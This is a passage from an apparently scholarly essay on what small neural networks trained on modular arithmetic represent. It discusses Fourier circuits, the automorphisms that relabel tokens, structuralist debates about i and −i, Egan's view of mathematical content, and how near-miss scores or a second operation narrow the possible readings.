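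$$\dot\alpha=2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \dot\beta=p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad \dot D=-p\Big(4\beta-\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin D$$

A wave grows fastest when its phases are aligned. If the misalignment D is 60°, the wave starts growing at half the rate of an aligned wave of the same size, and if D is more than 90°, it shrinks at first. Larger waves also grow faster, so a frequency that begins with large waves and a small misalignment soon outgrows the others. He et al. prove that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment outgrows the rest with high probability.

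The frequency number k does not appear in these equations. The competition between frequencies depends on their starting sizes and phases, and multiplying the tokens by u transfers these from one frequency to another. The lottery therefore agrees with the symmetry argument and supplies its mechanism. However, the equations describe only the early stage of training. He and colleagues found that ReLU neurons also develop small amounts of other frequencies, mainly multiples of the winning one.

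A theorem from June 2026 extends this to every finite group. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* considers squaring neurons with separate embeddings for the two inputs, random starting weights of fixed total size, and training on the full composition table. It proves that each neuron ends up with a single irreducible representation, together with its mirror image if that is different. Training increases a kind of energy that measures how well a neuron's three sets of weights fit together. It could also stop at a point where a neuron has a mixture of representations, but such points are either unstable or reachable only from a set of starting weights with probability zero.

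The proof uses a simplified loss that is accurate while the scores are small. The researchers bound the difference between the simplified and real training paths for any fixed length of time, but the bound grows as training continues. The theorem describes where the simplified path ends, and the bound doesn't show that real training ends there too. The experiments provide some evidence that it does. In a network trained on a noncommutative group of 21 elements, each of the 20 displayed neurons concentrated on one representation and its mirror image, and the network reached full accuracy.

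For commutative groups with an odd number of elements, the researchers also prove that when both inputs share an embedding, each neuron is equally likely to choose any representation except the trivial one, which assigns 1 to everything. At a prime modulus, relabelling already implies this for single neurons. Relabelling alone does not imply it at modulus 15, because automorphisms connect frequencies 1, 2, 4 and 7 with one another and 3 with 6, but leave 5 by itself. The theorem shows that all seven are equally likely. The extra uniformity comes from starting weights whose distribution has no preferred direction, and from an energy that treats all one-dimensional representations alike.

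That uniformity does not extend to representations of different dimensions. In the researchers' experiment on S₄, neurons learned higher-dimensional representations more often, even though low-dimensional ones can reach a higher energy. Their explanation is that a representation with larger matrices has more entries, so it usually starts with a larger share of the random weights. Chughtai and colleagues found a different pattern of preferences in networks trained on S₅. No relabelling connects representations of different dimensions, so a preference among them is compatible with the symmetry.

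A neuron does not always settle on one frequency. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) considers a network with one ReLU neuron, trained without weight decay on the full table for a prime modulus of at least 5. At first, the neuron fires only when both inputs are 0, and it lowers the score of the correct answer, 0. Training therefore reduces its input weights for token 0 until it no longer fires for any pair, after which its weights stop changing.

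The frozen weights have one value at token 0 and another at every other token. Apart from its average, this spike contains every frequency in equal amounts, so at modulus 7 each of the three frequencies has a third of the energy. Starting weights close to those in the example lead to a similar mixture, so random starting weights produce one with positive probability.

Memana gives stronger versions in an appendix, which he developed with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the neuron keeps firing but memorises a single entry of the table. Another uses ordinary gradient descent with fixed steps. The results do not cover Adam, momentum, random batches of training pairs or activation functions that are positive everywhere. They also concern a network that could not learn the whole table anyway, and a neuron that never fires does no harm in a larger network.

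The counterexample limits claims that training must produce a single frequency in each neuron, but it does not affect the symmetry argument, which does not depend on what neurons learn. Multiplication by u does not move a spike at token 0. If a neuron instead memorised 1 + 2 = 3, an equally likely run would produce one that had memorised u + 2u = 3u.

### What designers and readers add

One reply is that the tokens stand for numbers because the network's designers meant them to. The program that prepared the training data probably added two whole numbers, took the remainder and used the result as the position of the correct answer. On this view, position 5 stands for 5 because of its role in that program. If two designers used the same data, one for addition and the other for multiplication, their purposes would also determine which operation each network represents.

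Shagrir's theory is compatible with the view that training or use fixes the target. Shagrir calls the content of an artificial computing system "derivative", meaning that it is whatever an interpretation assigns to the system's states. Shea likewise counts deliberate design as one source of a task function.

The designers' intention adds a key that matches positions with numbers, and the key is not in the weights. Suppose a second designer lets position j stand for 3j modulo 7 and prepares the full table with that key. The list of correct positions is the same, so if both designers start from the same random weights and use the same procedure, their networks are identical to the last digit. If intention fixes the target, the two networks still represent different numbers in the same hidden state. This is consistent, since identical marks can mean different things in two languages. But someone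 who had only the weights could not discover the difference, and the difference would not explain how either network produces its answers.

Another reply is that the network's users fix the target. They type and read numerals, so the keyboard and printer connect each position to a number. This mapping is part of a working system rather than a designer's plan, and Shea's theory can appeal to the correlation between keyboard keys and positions. However, the mapping can change while the weights stay the same.

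Suppose someone rewires a modulus-7 calculator so that each key activates the position for three times its number, and the printer reverses the conversion. Typing 3 and 5 activates positions 2 and 1. The network outputs position 3, and the printer shows 1, the correct sum, so the user notices no difference. The wiring gives each position a definite number, but multiplying by any number from 1 to 6 would serve the user equally well. The calculator's correct answers therefore don't explain why it has this wiring rather than one of the other five.

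Use can do more to fix the target if the network's answers guide something other than more numerals. Suppose the network controls a turntable. Its inputs come from sensors that measure two turns someone wants to combine, and answer c turns the table by c sevenths of a full circle. The claim that position 1 stands for a turn of three sevenths would then fail as the mistaken reading of the bee dance did, because the table would stop in the wrong place. The target is now a set of physical turns, and a turn of one seventh differs from a turn of three sevenths in more than its place in a composition table. The motor and the sensors supply that difference, and the network's weights can be the same as before it was connected to the turntable.

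## The view that nothing remains to be settled

A network for addition modulo 7 gives correct sums under six readings of its tokens. The views discussed so far treat these readings as rivals, so either something selects one of them or the question stays open. Another view holds that the readings are compatible, because the network represents the structure of the seven-element group. Two readings related by an automorphism then describe the same content, much as "2 metres" and "6.56 feet" describe the same length.

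Relabelling the states closely resembles changing units of length. Converting metres to feet multiplies every number by about 3.28, but sums of lengths remain correct, and a plank that was twice as long as another still is. Multiplying every label by 3 modulo 7 also preserves sums and ratios, and changes only which number goes with which state.

On this view, the hidden states therefore keep much of their content, since whatever is true under all six readings remains. The state for token 0 stands for the identity under every reading. The state for token 5 always stands for four times what the state for token 3 stands for, because 4 × 3 is 5 modulo 7 and multiplying both labels by the same number preserves this relation. Only claims that depend on the choice of reading, such as "this state stands for 3", are lost.

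How many distinctions between elements are lost depends on the group. Modulo 10, the number 5 keeps its label under all four automorphisms, so a state can stand for 5 itself, but 1, 3, 7 and 9 can exchange labels, and so can 2, 4, 6 and 8. In S₅, where the automorphisms rename the five objects, a state can stand for a swap of two objects but not for the swap of objects 1 and 2 in particular.

The case for the view comes from the philosophy of mathematics and the philosophy of cognitive science. Neither literature has these networks in mind.

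### The two square roots of −1

Complex numbers have the form a + bi, where a and b are real numbers and i² = −1. The number −i also squares to −1. Complex conjugation sends a + bi to a − bi, so it exchanges i and −i, and it preserves every sum and product. For example, (2 + 3i)(1 + i) = −1 + 5i, and (2 − 3i)(1 − i) = −1 − 5i. Any description of i in terms of addition, multiplication and the real numbers therefore also fits −i.

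Robert Brandom raised this as a problem for Gottlob Frege, who wanted number words to name definite objects, in *The Significance of Complex Numbers for Frege's Philosophy of Mathematics* (1996). We can describe −i as the negative of i only after choosing which square root of −1 to call i, and no description distinguishes the two roots before that choice.

Structuralists face a sharper problem, because they hold that numbers are merely positions in a structure. Stewart Shapiro defends a version called ante rem structuralism, on which structures and their positions are real objects whether or not anything exemplifies them. As Wigglesworth (2018) recounts, John Burgess, Geoffrey Hellman and Jukka Keränen developed an objection to this version:

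1. A number is only a position in a structure, so all its properties are structural.
2. Conjugation exchanges i and −i, so they have the same structural properties. As *What i and -i could not be* puts the point, a complete structural description of one also completely describes the other.
3. Things that share all their properties are one thing (a principle known as the identity of indiscernibles).
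4. Therefore i = −i.

The conclusion that i = −i is false. Adding i to both sides gives 2i = 0, so i would be 0 and its square would be 0 instead of −1.

The same reasoning has a worse consequence for addition modulo 7, where it would reduce the whole group to one element. An automorphism can carry any nonzero element to any other, so all six would be a single element x. The sum 1 + 1 = 2 would then become x + x = x, which makes x equal to 0. Anyone who holds that the six readings describe one content must therefore not conclude that the six nonzero states all stand for the same thing.

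### Why i and −i are still two

James Ladyman (2005) replied that a relation can distinguish i from −i even if no description picks out either one. Each is the negative of the other, but neither is its own negative, so there must be two of them. The same argument works for any two nonzero elements modulo a prime. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the relation is "four times", because 5 is four times 3 but no nonzero element is four times itself.

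The reply does not cover every structure. *Realistic structuralism's identity crisis* points out that in some structures, different positions bear exactly the same relations to everything, including themselves. For example, in a diagram of two dots with no lines, the pattern of lines does not distinguish the dots.

Shapiro gave a more general reply in *Identity, indiscernibility, and ante rem structuralism* (2008). He denies that mathematical objects need any distinguishing feature. Ordinary mathematics takes identity for granted and, in a sense, cannot define it. He suggests that "i" works like a parameter, a letter introduced partway through a proof. After proving that −1 has a square root, a mathematician can write "let i be such a root", and nothing that follows depends on which root it is. In the modulus-7 network, "1" could work the same way. We can call any nonzero state 1, and the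 labels of the other states follow, because each is a sum of 1s.

Normand (2018), in *Criteria of identity and the hermeneutic goal of ante rem structuralism*, criticises this appeal to mathematical practice. He reads the identity problem as a challenge to the philosophical claim that mathematical objects are places in universals. The criticism matters less for networks, because their hidden states are patterns of activation and nobody doubts that there are seven of them. The view about networks requires only that two things can be interchangeable without being identical.

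Doherty and Dewhurst come closest to stating the view for machines in *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation*. They respond to Doherty's earlier argument, in *Computational Individuation*, that if structure alone identifies a computer's digits, then 0 and 1 are the same digit because they have the same structural profile, which is absurd.

Their answer draws on David Hilbert, who held that a structure exists if its axioms are consistent. Adding "there are two roots of −1" to the axioms of arithmetic produces no contradiction, so there are two, however symmetrical they are. Similarly, flipping an isosceles triangle exchanges its equal sides, but the triangle still has two equal sides. A binary computer needs two digits, and it does not matter which is 0.

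Doherty and Dewhurst then imagine an engineer who wants to find out what an unfamiliar device computes. They argue that she has finished once she has matched the physical structure, including its symmetries, with an abstract one. She can label the interchangeable parts as she likes, because there is "no fact of the matter" for her to discover. Interpretability researchers are in much the same position when they work backwards from a network's weights.

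That paper's examples are AND and OR gates. These are a harder case than the networks because swapping a gate's two digits changes the function it computes, so one could reject the conclusion for gates and still accept it for networks.

### From two roots to a whole circle

Frequencies k and −k are related exactly as i and −i are. If we write the points on a circle as complex numbers, exchanging i and −i turns the circle for k into the circle for −k. Choosing whether to report the circuit at frequency 14 or at 99 is therefore the same as choosing which square root of −1 to call i.

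For a prime modulus, the likeness extends to all the nonzero elements. Modulo 7 and at frequency 1, let ω be the point for token 1. The points for tokens 2 to 6 are then ω² to ω⁶, and all six points satisfy

$$1+x+x^2+x^3+x^4+x^5+x^6=0$$

just as i and −i both satisfy x² + 1 = 0. The equation has no simpler factors with rational coefficients, so any equation with rational coefficients that holds for one of the six points holds for them all. Replacing ω with ω³ throughout preserves every sum and product of numbers built from ω and the rational numbers. It also moves each token a to the point that belonged to 3a, which is the relabelling that multiplies by 3.

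This extension concerns only the algebra. Of the five replacements that change anything, only conjugation also preserves the distances between points on the circle.

Interpretability researchers often work as if the choice of frequency did not matter. Nanda and colleagues found circuits at five frequencies and described them as one algorithm with frequency as a free parameter. McCracken and colleagues convert every neuron to frequency 1 before comparing networks. This practice resembles the view but does not commit researchers to it. They can treat two circuits as the same algorithm and still hold that the circuits' states stand for different numbers, just as two clerks can add by the same method while working on different accounts.

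### Mathematical content and the gloss on it

The debate about i and −i concerns relabellings within one domain, so it gives no reason to stop asking whether the tokens stand for remainders, days or turns. A defender of the view can turn to Frances Egan's account of computational explanation for such a reason.

Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, separates a computational theory from what she calls its "intentional gloss". The theory specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the algorithm it uses, the physical structures involved, and relevant facts about its normal environment. The gloss describes the mechanism as representing whatever the investigator wants to explain, such as the edges of objects.

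One of her examples is reaching for an object. On one theory, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. A sailor who knows the positions of his ship and a buried treasure relative to his home port can use the same function, subtraction, to find his course.

Egan also imagines a visual mechanism whose states track edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an exact copy of the mechanism tracks shadows. A textbook for both planets might have to describe the mechanism as representing "edgedows", a property that covers both edges and shadows. Readers on Earth would find this unhelpful and prefer "edges". She concludes that the choice of ordinary content depends partly on the audience's interests, while the mathematical description is the same on both planets.

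On this view, we don't have to decide whether the modulus-7 network really represents remainders, days of the week or turns of a seven-sided figure. The theory is that the network adds modulo 7. Describing it in terms of days or turns is a gloss, which people can choose to suit their purpose.

On Egan's definition, a system computes addition if there is a mapping from its states to numbers under which the state it ends in corresponds to the sum. The network has six such mappings, and the definition requires only one, so the theory does not have to assign a particular number to each state.

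She also holds that computational states have their mathematical content essentially. By this she means that the theory characterises a mechanism by the function it computes. That function is the same under all six mappings. The claim would be awkward if the content of a state were the number 3, because five other numbers would fit equally well.

More recently, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, Egan sees little point in asking whether neural structures "really" represent specific vectors. One could easily say the same about whether a hidden state really represents 3, although her examples do not involve automorphisms.

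Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, reports that Egan compares mathematical content to measurement. A mass of seven grams corresponds to the number 7 on a scale but has no meaningful relation to the number itself. Orlandi then asks whether a mere mapping like this should be called "content".

The question is a serious one for the view because a seven-sided figure also has the structure of the seven-element group, yet it does not normally represent anything. A defender can reply that the network, unlike the figure, uses its structure to produce answers to questions. But this reply appeals to how the structure is used, at least to explain why the network represents anything.

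Orlandi also disputes that ordinary content is only a gloss. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and in what context. By the same reasoning, a network that controls a turntable would represent particular turns, and only one of the six readings would be right. This objection is weaker for the networks in the experiments, because their answers go only to a program that compares them with stored tokens.

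### Addition modulo 112 or multiplication modulo 113?

Discrete logarithms map multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 113 onto addition modulo 112, so the two operations have the same structure. If a network represents only structure, networks trained on the two operations represent exactly the same thing. Yet the operations seem plainly different, since someone who writes 12 when asked for 5 × 7 has made a mistake.

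Shagrir argues similarly against Egan that if a computational theory cannot distinguish AND from OR, then mathematical content is not part of the theory but a gloss, like the rest of the content. The same would follow here, because addition modulo 112 and multiplication modulo 113 are different functions on different numbers, and the causal organisation of one network fits both.

Egan responds in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the external facts in Shagrir's example are causal facts, not facts about representation. The gate receives different voltages in the two arrangements. She argues that specifying how the gate behaves under each voltage leaves nothing about its computation indeterminate.

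The networks allow a harder version of the case, because designers who intend different operations can supply identical training data. Any causal difference would then lie outside the network and its training data, for instance in the program that prepared the data or in the keyboard that turns numerals into tokens.

A defender of the view can accept this and say that the difference between the operations is real but lies outside the network. Structuralists in mathematics distinguish a structure from the systems that exemplify it. The remainders modulo 112 under addition and the nonzero remainders modulo 113 under multiplication are different systems that exemplify the same structure, the cyclic group of 112 elements. On this reply, the network represents the group, and its surroundings connect it with one system or the other.

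A drawback of this reply is that "addition" never fully answers the question of what the network by itself represents, because "multiplication" would answer it just as well.

A more modest version of the view accepts that training or use settles whether the network adds or multiplies, and claims only that nothing remains to be settled among automorphisms. This version is easier to defend because the 48 ways of reading the network as adding modulo 112 all attribute the same function on the same numbers to it, whereas reading it as multiplying attributes a different function on different numbers.

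### Tokens 1 and 5 behave differently

The modulus-7 network outputs 2 when both inputs are token 1 and 3 when both are token 5. Its weights for the two tokens also differ. At frequency 1, token 1 is at an angle of about 51° and token 5 is at about 257°. A critic may ask how two assignments can be equally good if they exchange tokens that differ this much.

The defender can reply that these are differences between tokens. In both cases the network has doubled its input. Token 1 is the one whose double is token 2, but multiplying all the labels by 5 turns this into the equally true statement that token 5 is the one whose double is token 3. Any description of token 1 that uses only the table of sums and names no other nonzero token also fits token 5.

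The minus sign in "−i" is part of the notation and does not distinguish one square root of −1 from the other. If mathematicians had called that root j, then i would be −j. Similarly, an angle of 51° is a fact about the network's weights, but it does not show that the token at that angle is the number 1.

This reply relies on an exact symmetry, which a single mistake can destroy. Suppose the network answers 2 instead of 1 when the left input is 3 and the right input is 5, and gets every other pair right. Then 3 and 5 are the only two inputs whose order affects the answer, so a relabelling that preserves the table must either keep both labels or exchange them. Exchanging them would turn 5 + 5 = 3 into 3 + 3 = 5, but 3 + 3 is 6. If both labels stay the same, the correct sums fix all the others, since 3 + 3 fixes 6, 3 + 6 fixes 2, 5 + 6 fixes 4, and 0 and 1 follow.

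The faulty table therefore has no automorphism except the identity. Taken literally, the view implies that one wrong answer gave each of the six nonzero states a definite place it had lacked, which is hard to believe.

The obvious remedy is to say that the network computes the group operation it almost carries out, and to count its occasional deviations as errors. Egan allows this, since a malfunctioning device can misrepresent the value of its function, and describing a device's competence often involves some idealisation.

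But the idealisation needs a standard, because without one there would be as much reason to choose the faulty table as the correct one. If the neurons combine rotations as they should and a few stray weights cause the mistake, the circuit itself can provide the standard. In a network without such a circuit, the standard would have to come from its training task, and the view would then depend on the network's history as well as its structure.

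## Whether near-miss answers narrow the possible assignments

The number of possible assignments depends partly on how much of the network counts as structure. If only the token table counts, a network for addition modulo 7 has six equally good assignments. But the network also scores wrong answers, and some score closer to the right answer than others. Most relabellings that keep every sum true would change which wrong answers come close, so counting these near misses as structure leaves fewer assignments.

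### The logit profile

In the simplest circuits, a candidate's score depends only on how far it is from the right answer, which is d = c − (a + b) modulo p. Adding up the circuits for all the learned frequencies gives the network's logit profile:

$$L(d)=\sum_k w_k\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{p}$$

Here w_k is the strength of the circuit at frequency k. If we multiply every label by u, an answer that was off by d becomes off by ud. The relabelling therefore preserves the profile only if

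$$L(ud)=L(d)\quad\text{for every } d$$

Replacing d with ud turns the cosine for frequency k into the cosine for frequency uk. The condition holds exactly when frequencies k and uk always have the same strength, counting k and −k as one frequency. For modulus 7 and circuits of strength 1, the profiles are:

| Frequencies | Right answer | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 3 | Automorphisms that preserve the profile |
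|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 6 |

With frequencies 1 and 2, doubling the labels changes the profile because answers off by 1 and by 2 have different scores. Tripling fails for the same reason, so only multiplication by 1 or −1 preserves the profile. Multiplication by −1 always preserves it because mirror-image circuits give the same scores, so near misses can't be used to distinguish a step forwards from a step backwards. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer has the same score, so all six automorphisms preserve the profile.

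Some sets of frequencies narrow the possible assignments only partly. Modulo 13, multiplying by 5 takes frequency 1 to 5, and takes 5 to 25, which is −1 and so counts as frequency 1. If a network has equally strong circuits at 1 and 5, four of the twelve automorphisms therefore remain possible: multiplication by 1, 5, 8 and 12. The network's nearest misses are the answers off by 2 and by 3, which tie with a score of 0.69, compared with 2 for the right answer.

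Multiplication by u moves the frequencies round in cycles of equal length, and it preserves a set of learned frequencies only if the set consists of whole cycles. The cycle length must therefore divide both the number of learned frequencies and the total number, (p − 1)/2. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five of the 56 frequencies for modulus 113. No number greater than 1 divides both 5 and 56, so only two of the 112 automorphisms preserve its profile, however strong each of its circuits is.

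The near misses in that network need not be numerically close to the correct answer. If its five circuits are equally strong, the best wrong answers are off by 16 and score 2.59, while an answer off by only 1 scores −1.97.

In the permutation group S₅, by contrast, scores that follow the trace formula rule out none of the 120 automorphisms. But with the numbers −2 to 2 from the earlier example, only two renamings of the objects preserve the scores of the circuit that Wu and colleagues found, one that keeps the objects in order and one that reverses them.

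### Why training might flatten the profile

Each cosine sums to zero over all p distances, so the wrong answers have an average score of −L(0)/(p − 1), whichever frequencies the network uses. The best wrong answer can't score below this average, and equals it only when all wrong answers tie. For a fixed total strength, a flat profile therefore gives the right answer its largest possible lead. With a total strength of 1 and modulus 7, the lead is 0.38 for one frequency, 0.80 for two and 1.17 for all three.

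The first explicit solution, in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, has a flat profile because its weights include every frequency, whose cosines add up to a single spike at the right answer. A wider hidden layer adds copies of the same frequencies with different phases, which cancel the unwanted terms more completely.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explained why training might lead there. They studied the margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer on the input pair where that lead is smallest. For squaring neurons, a prime modulus and a fixed total size of the weights, they proved that every network with the largest possible margin has two properties:

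- Each neuron uses a single frequency and meets the phase condition.
- Every frequency occurs in at least one neuron.

The proof also implies that all wrong answers get the same score in such a network. It limits the correct answer's lead over the average wrong answer, and the lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer can reach that limit only if no wrong answer scores above the average.

The result applies less directly to trained networks, because it relies on an earlier theorem about the network with the lowest possible loss when the penalty on large weights is vanishingly small, and gradient descent need not find that network. The result also uses an unusual measure of weight size, the sum of the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. Still, when Morwani and colleagues trained 500 neurons on addition modulo 71, the neurons spread almost evenly over the 35 frequencies, both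 with squaring neurons and with ReLU neurons under an ordinary penalty.

A network can have a flat profile, with every wrong answer scored equally, without combining rotations. Morwani and colleagues also describe a network that memorises the whole table using two neurons for each input pair, or 98 neurons for modulus 7. It gives the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0. These scores are consistent with all six assignments, as are those of an ideal network with every frequency.

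### Architecture and learning rules

Most networks in this literature use only some of the frequencies, apart from those with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs. Modulus 59 has 29 frequencies, and because 29 is prime, only two automorphisms survive for any network that uses some but not all of them. If a network uses all 29 equally, 58 survive. So two networks with the same token table can differ in how many assignments their near misses allow, only because one has an extra layer.

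A network could also use a single frequency, which would give it the most uneven profile relative to its total strength. McCracken and colleagues report that such solutions are rare and appear only at the edge of the training settings they searched.

The activation function affects the shape of the input waves. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports that in hand-built networks, square input waves give the highest accuracy with ReLU, and cosines do best with squaring. But if a circuit's output weights are cosines, its scores vary as a cosine across the candidate answers, whatever the shape of its input waves.

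The learning rule matters too. *Grokking Can Be Steered* describes an experiment on addition modulo 31, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. In ordinary training with Adam, some neurons in the first layer receive much larger gradients than others. The researchers rescaled these gradients to the same size before passing them to Adam. This raised the effective number of neurons in that layer from about 154 to 254, and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

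Those figures count neurons, and a network can use more neurons without using more frequencies. To count frequencies, the researchers kept only the strongest ones in the input weights and measured test accuracy again:

| Frequencies kept, out of 15 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57% | 97% | 100% |
| Equalised gradients | 42% | 86% | 96% |

The equalised networks relied on more frequencies, so the learning rule changed which features they used as well as how many neurons carried them. But the strongest frequencies still mattered more than randomly chosen ones, so the networks did not spread their computation evenly over all 15 frequencies.

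### Near misses that rule nothing out

A network can have strong near misses that don't narrow the assignments at all. When both inputs share the same weights, the circuits also give some support to the answers 2a and 2b. He and colleagues worked out what happens when such a network has squaring neurons, evenly spread phases and every frequency in equal amounts. Apart from an overall scale, the score of answer c is

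$$-1+\frac p2\,[c=a+b]+\frac p4\,[c=2a]+\frac p4\,[c=2b]$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it is true modulo p and 0 if it is false.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the right answer, 1, scores 2.5. The near misses, 6 and 3, are the doubles of the inputs and score 0.75. All other answers score −1. The near misses don't depend on distance from the right answer. Doubling a number means adding it to itself, so any relabelling that preserves addition also preserves doubles. For example, multiplying all the labels by 3 changes the inputs to 2 and 1 and the near misses to 4 and 2, which are again the inputs' doubles. The near misses therefore rule out none of the six possible assignments.

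The explicit weights in *Grokking modular arithmetic* show a weaker version of this pattern. At modulus 97, the output for answer 6 responds most to pairs that add up to 6, but it also responds slightly when doubling either input gives 6 or when the first input minus the second is 6. Automorphisms preserve differences as well as sums, so these extra responses don't exclude any assignments either. Near misses narrow the possible assignments only when the group operation alone can't define them.

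### How well the profile describes real networks

In a trained network, the distance from the right answer explains only part of a score. The profile fitted Nanda and colleagues' transformer closely, but in the modulus-31 experiment, functions of the distance explained only 57% of the variance in the scores under ordinary training and 42% with equalised gradients. They explained 90% under deep feedback control, a learning rule in which a controller pushes the output towards the correct answer during training. Even so, for ordinary training and equalised gradients, profiles fitted to the training pairs alone ranked the right answer first for every held-out pair.

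The results in *Grokking Can Be Steered* also indicate that the profile changes from run to run. Scores from two ordinary runs with the same training pairs but different starting weights had a correlation of 0.45, and the parts of the scores that distance didn't explain had a correlation of 0.24. Identical profiles would have a correlation of 1, and any two profiles that peak at the right answer are somewhat alike. If distance explains 57% of the variance in both runs, the correlation between their profiles must be about 0.6.

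A more direct test would be to disturb a network and record its mistakes. If the profile determines which mistakes it makes, a modulus-113 network with the five frequencies above should often be off by 16 and rarely by 1. The deletion results at modulus 31 include only accuracy, not which wrong answers the network gave, so the link between the profile and actual errors is still a prediction.

### Should distances count?

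One argument for counting near misses is that they are part of the network's behaviour. The token table records only the highest-scoring answer, but a network's scores also define a probability for each answer. With frequencies 1 and 2 at modulus 7 and the scores in the table above, the right answer has a probability of 59%. Each answer that is off by 1 has 12%, each that is off by 3 has 6%, and each that is off by 2 has 2.6%. If a program drew answers at random with these probabilities, someone could recover the order of the profile from those answers without looking inside the network.

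The same distances exist inside the network. If the squared radius of each circle equals the strength of its circuit, the squared distance between the embeddings of tokens a and b is

$$2\,\big[L(0)-L(a-b)\big]$$

For frequencies 1 and 2 modulo 7, the squared distance is 3.20 between tokens one apart, 6.25 between tokens two apart and 4.55 between tokens three apart. Theories of structural representation that rely on physical relations among internal states usually allow distances as one of those relations. If distances count, the network's structure is nearly unique, leaving only the choice between a circle and its mirror image, as with i and −i.

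These distances are hard to find in the target, because the integers modulo 7 have sums but no built-in measure of closeness. One could borrow the distances round a clock face, on which 1 and 2 are neighbours. A network that uses only frequency 1 fits these distances, because its scores fall steadily as the distance grows. A network that uses only frequency 2 fits them if we double all the labels, so that token 1 stands for 2. It also fits if we then reverse the signs, so that token 1 stands for 5. Requiring a fit to clock distances would therefore select readings that the network's designers never intended. If a network uses frequencies 1 and 2 together, none of the six readings fits, because the scores don't fall steadily with distance.

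One could instead define closeness among the numbers by copying it from the network. Newman's objection applies here as it did in the example of the seven towns. The network would be guaranteed to fit the target, so the fit would be no evidence that the network represents distances among numbers.

Chance also affects which answers are near misses. At modulus 7, training is equally likely to produce the frequency pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The closest wrong answers are off by 1 with the first pair, by 2 with the second and by 3 with the third. All three networks can have the same token table. If these distances count towards the assignment, token 1 has a different place in the structure of each network, even though every sum involving it is the same.

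The result also depends on how large a difference must be to count. Suppose a network has all three frequencies, but the circuit at frequency 3 is 2% weaker than the others. The wrong answers then score −0.48, −0.51 and −0.50 at distances 1, 2 and 3, while the right answer scores 2.98. If any difference counts, these scores eliminate four of the six assignments. Real networks never have exactly equal circuits, so this strict rule would leave two assignments in almost every case. A rule that ignores small differences needs a threshold, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

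Those who leave distances out have to explain why a measurable feature of the network is irrelevant to what it represents. The best explanation is that the training loss depends on how high the wrong answers score but not on which wrong answer gets which score. By the symmetry argument, multiplying all the tokens by u moves the near misses to other answers without changing the total loss. How high the best wrong answer scores therefore helps explain how reliable the network is, but which answer it is does not.

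This is a principled reason to ignore the distances, but it depends on what the network was trained to do. It would not apply to a network whose loss was greater for answers further from the right one. Someone who holds that structure alone determines content can't use this reason, because two networks with identical weights could have been trained on different tasks. They would have to take the distances into account or find a reason within the structure itself to ignore them.

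## Whether other operations, number order or input encoding remove the symmetry

When a network learns only addition modulo 7, nothing in the arithmetic favours one of the six assignments over the others. Other tasks include structure that could single out the token for 1. Multiplication has an element that leaves every number unchanged, the whole numbers have an order, and some input encodings represent certain numbers similarly. Whether this structure singles out the token depends on how designers connect it to the tokens and on whether the trained network uses the same internal states for both addition and the extra structure.

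### Adding multiplication

Suppose one relabelling preserves both the addition table and the multiplication table of a prime modulus. Since it preserves addition, it multiplies every label by some nonzero number u. Since it also preserves multiplication,

$$(ua)(ub)=u(ab)\quad\text{for all } a \text{ and } b$$

With a = b = 1, this becomes u² = u. Every nonzero number has an inverse modulo a prime, so we can divide both sides by u and get u = 1. The only relabelling that preserves both tables is therefore the one that changes nothing.

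Modulo 7, for example, tripling the labels turns the true product 2 × 3 = 6 into 6 × 2 = 4, which is false because 6 × 2 is 5. Only multiplication by 1 leaves every number unchanged, so a relabelling that preserves products must keep 1 in place. If it also preserves sums, it must keep 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so every other number in place. The proof also works for composite moduli, because the automorphisms of addition are multiplications by numbers that have inverses.

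Multiplication alone does not remove the symmetry. Modulo 113, 48 relabellings preserve multiplication and 112 preserve addition, but only the identity preserves both.

Many other operations remove less of the symmetry, or none. A multiplier u survives if applying the operation to ua and ub gives u times the old answer. The table counts the multipliers that survive when a network learns addition and a second operation with the same tokens:

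| Second operation | Condition on u | Survivors modulo 7 | Survivors modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a − b | none | 6 | 96 |
| 2a + b | none | 6 | 96 |
| (a + b)⁴ | u³ = 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (a + b)³ | u² = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ab | u = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a² + b² | u = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training on products as well as sums strengthens the view that training fixes the target. Five of the six readings then make some training examples false, so the feedback can single out the intended one.

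A critic can still keep a rejected reading by changing the second operation. If every token stands for three times its usual number modulo 7, the network still adds, but its other operation becomes 5xy instead of xy. For example, it combines 6 and 2 into 4, which is 5 × 12 modulo 7. This is Putnam's manoeuvre again, but now the critic has to replace multiplication with a less simple operation. A preference for natural relations can therefore be used to choose between the readings, which was not possible with addition alone.

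All of this is compatible with the view that there is no fact about which interpretation is correct when interpretations differ only by an automorphism. The addition and multiplication tables together have only the identity automorphism, so someone who holds that view can still say that a state represents 3 in particular.

### Separate answers for each operation

The proof assumes that sums and products use the same list of tokens. Several recent experiments use a different design. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), transformers learn x + y, xy and x² + y² modulo 97 at the same time. The three tasks share a token embedding and the main body of the network, but each has its own unembedding with 97 outputs.

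In this design all 96 multipliers survive. If we multiply the labels of the inputs by u, we can multiply the labels of the sums by u and those of the products and sums of squares by u²:

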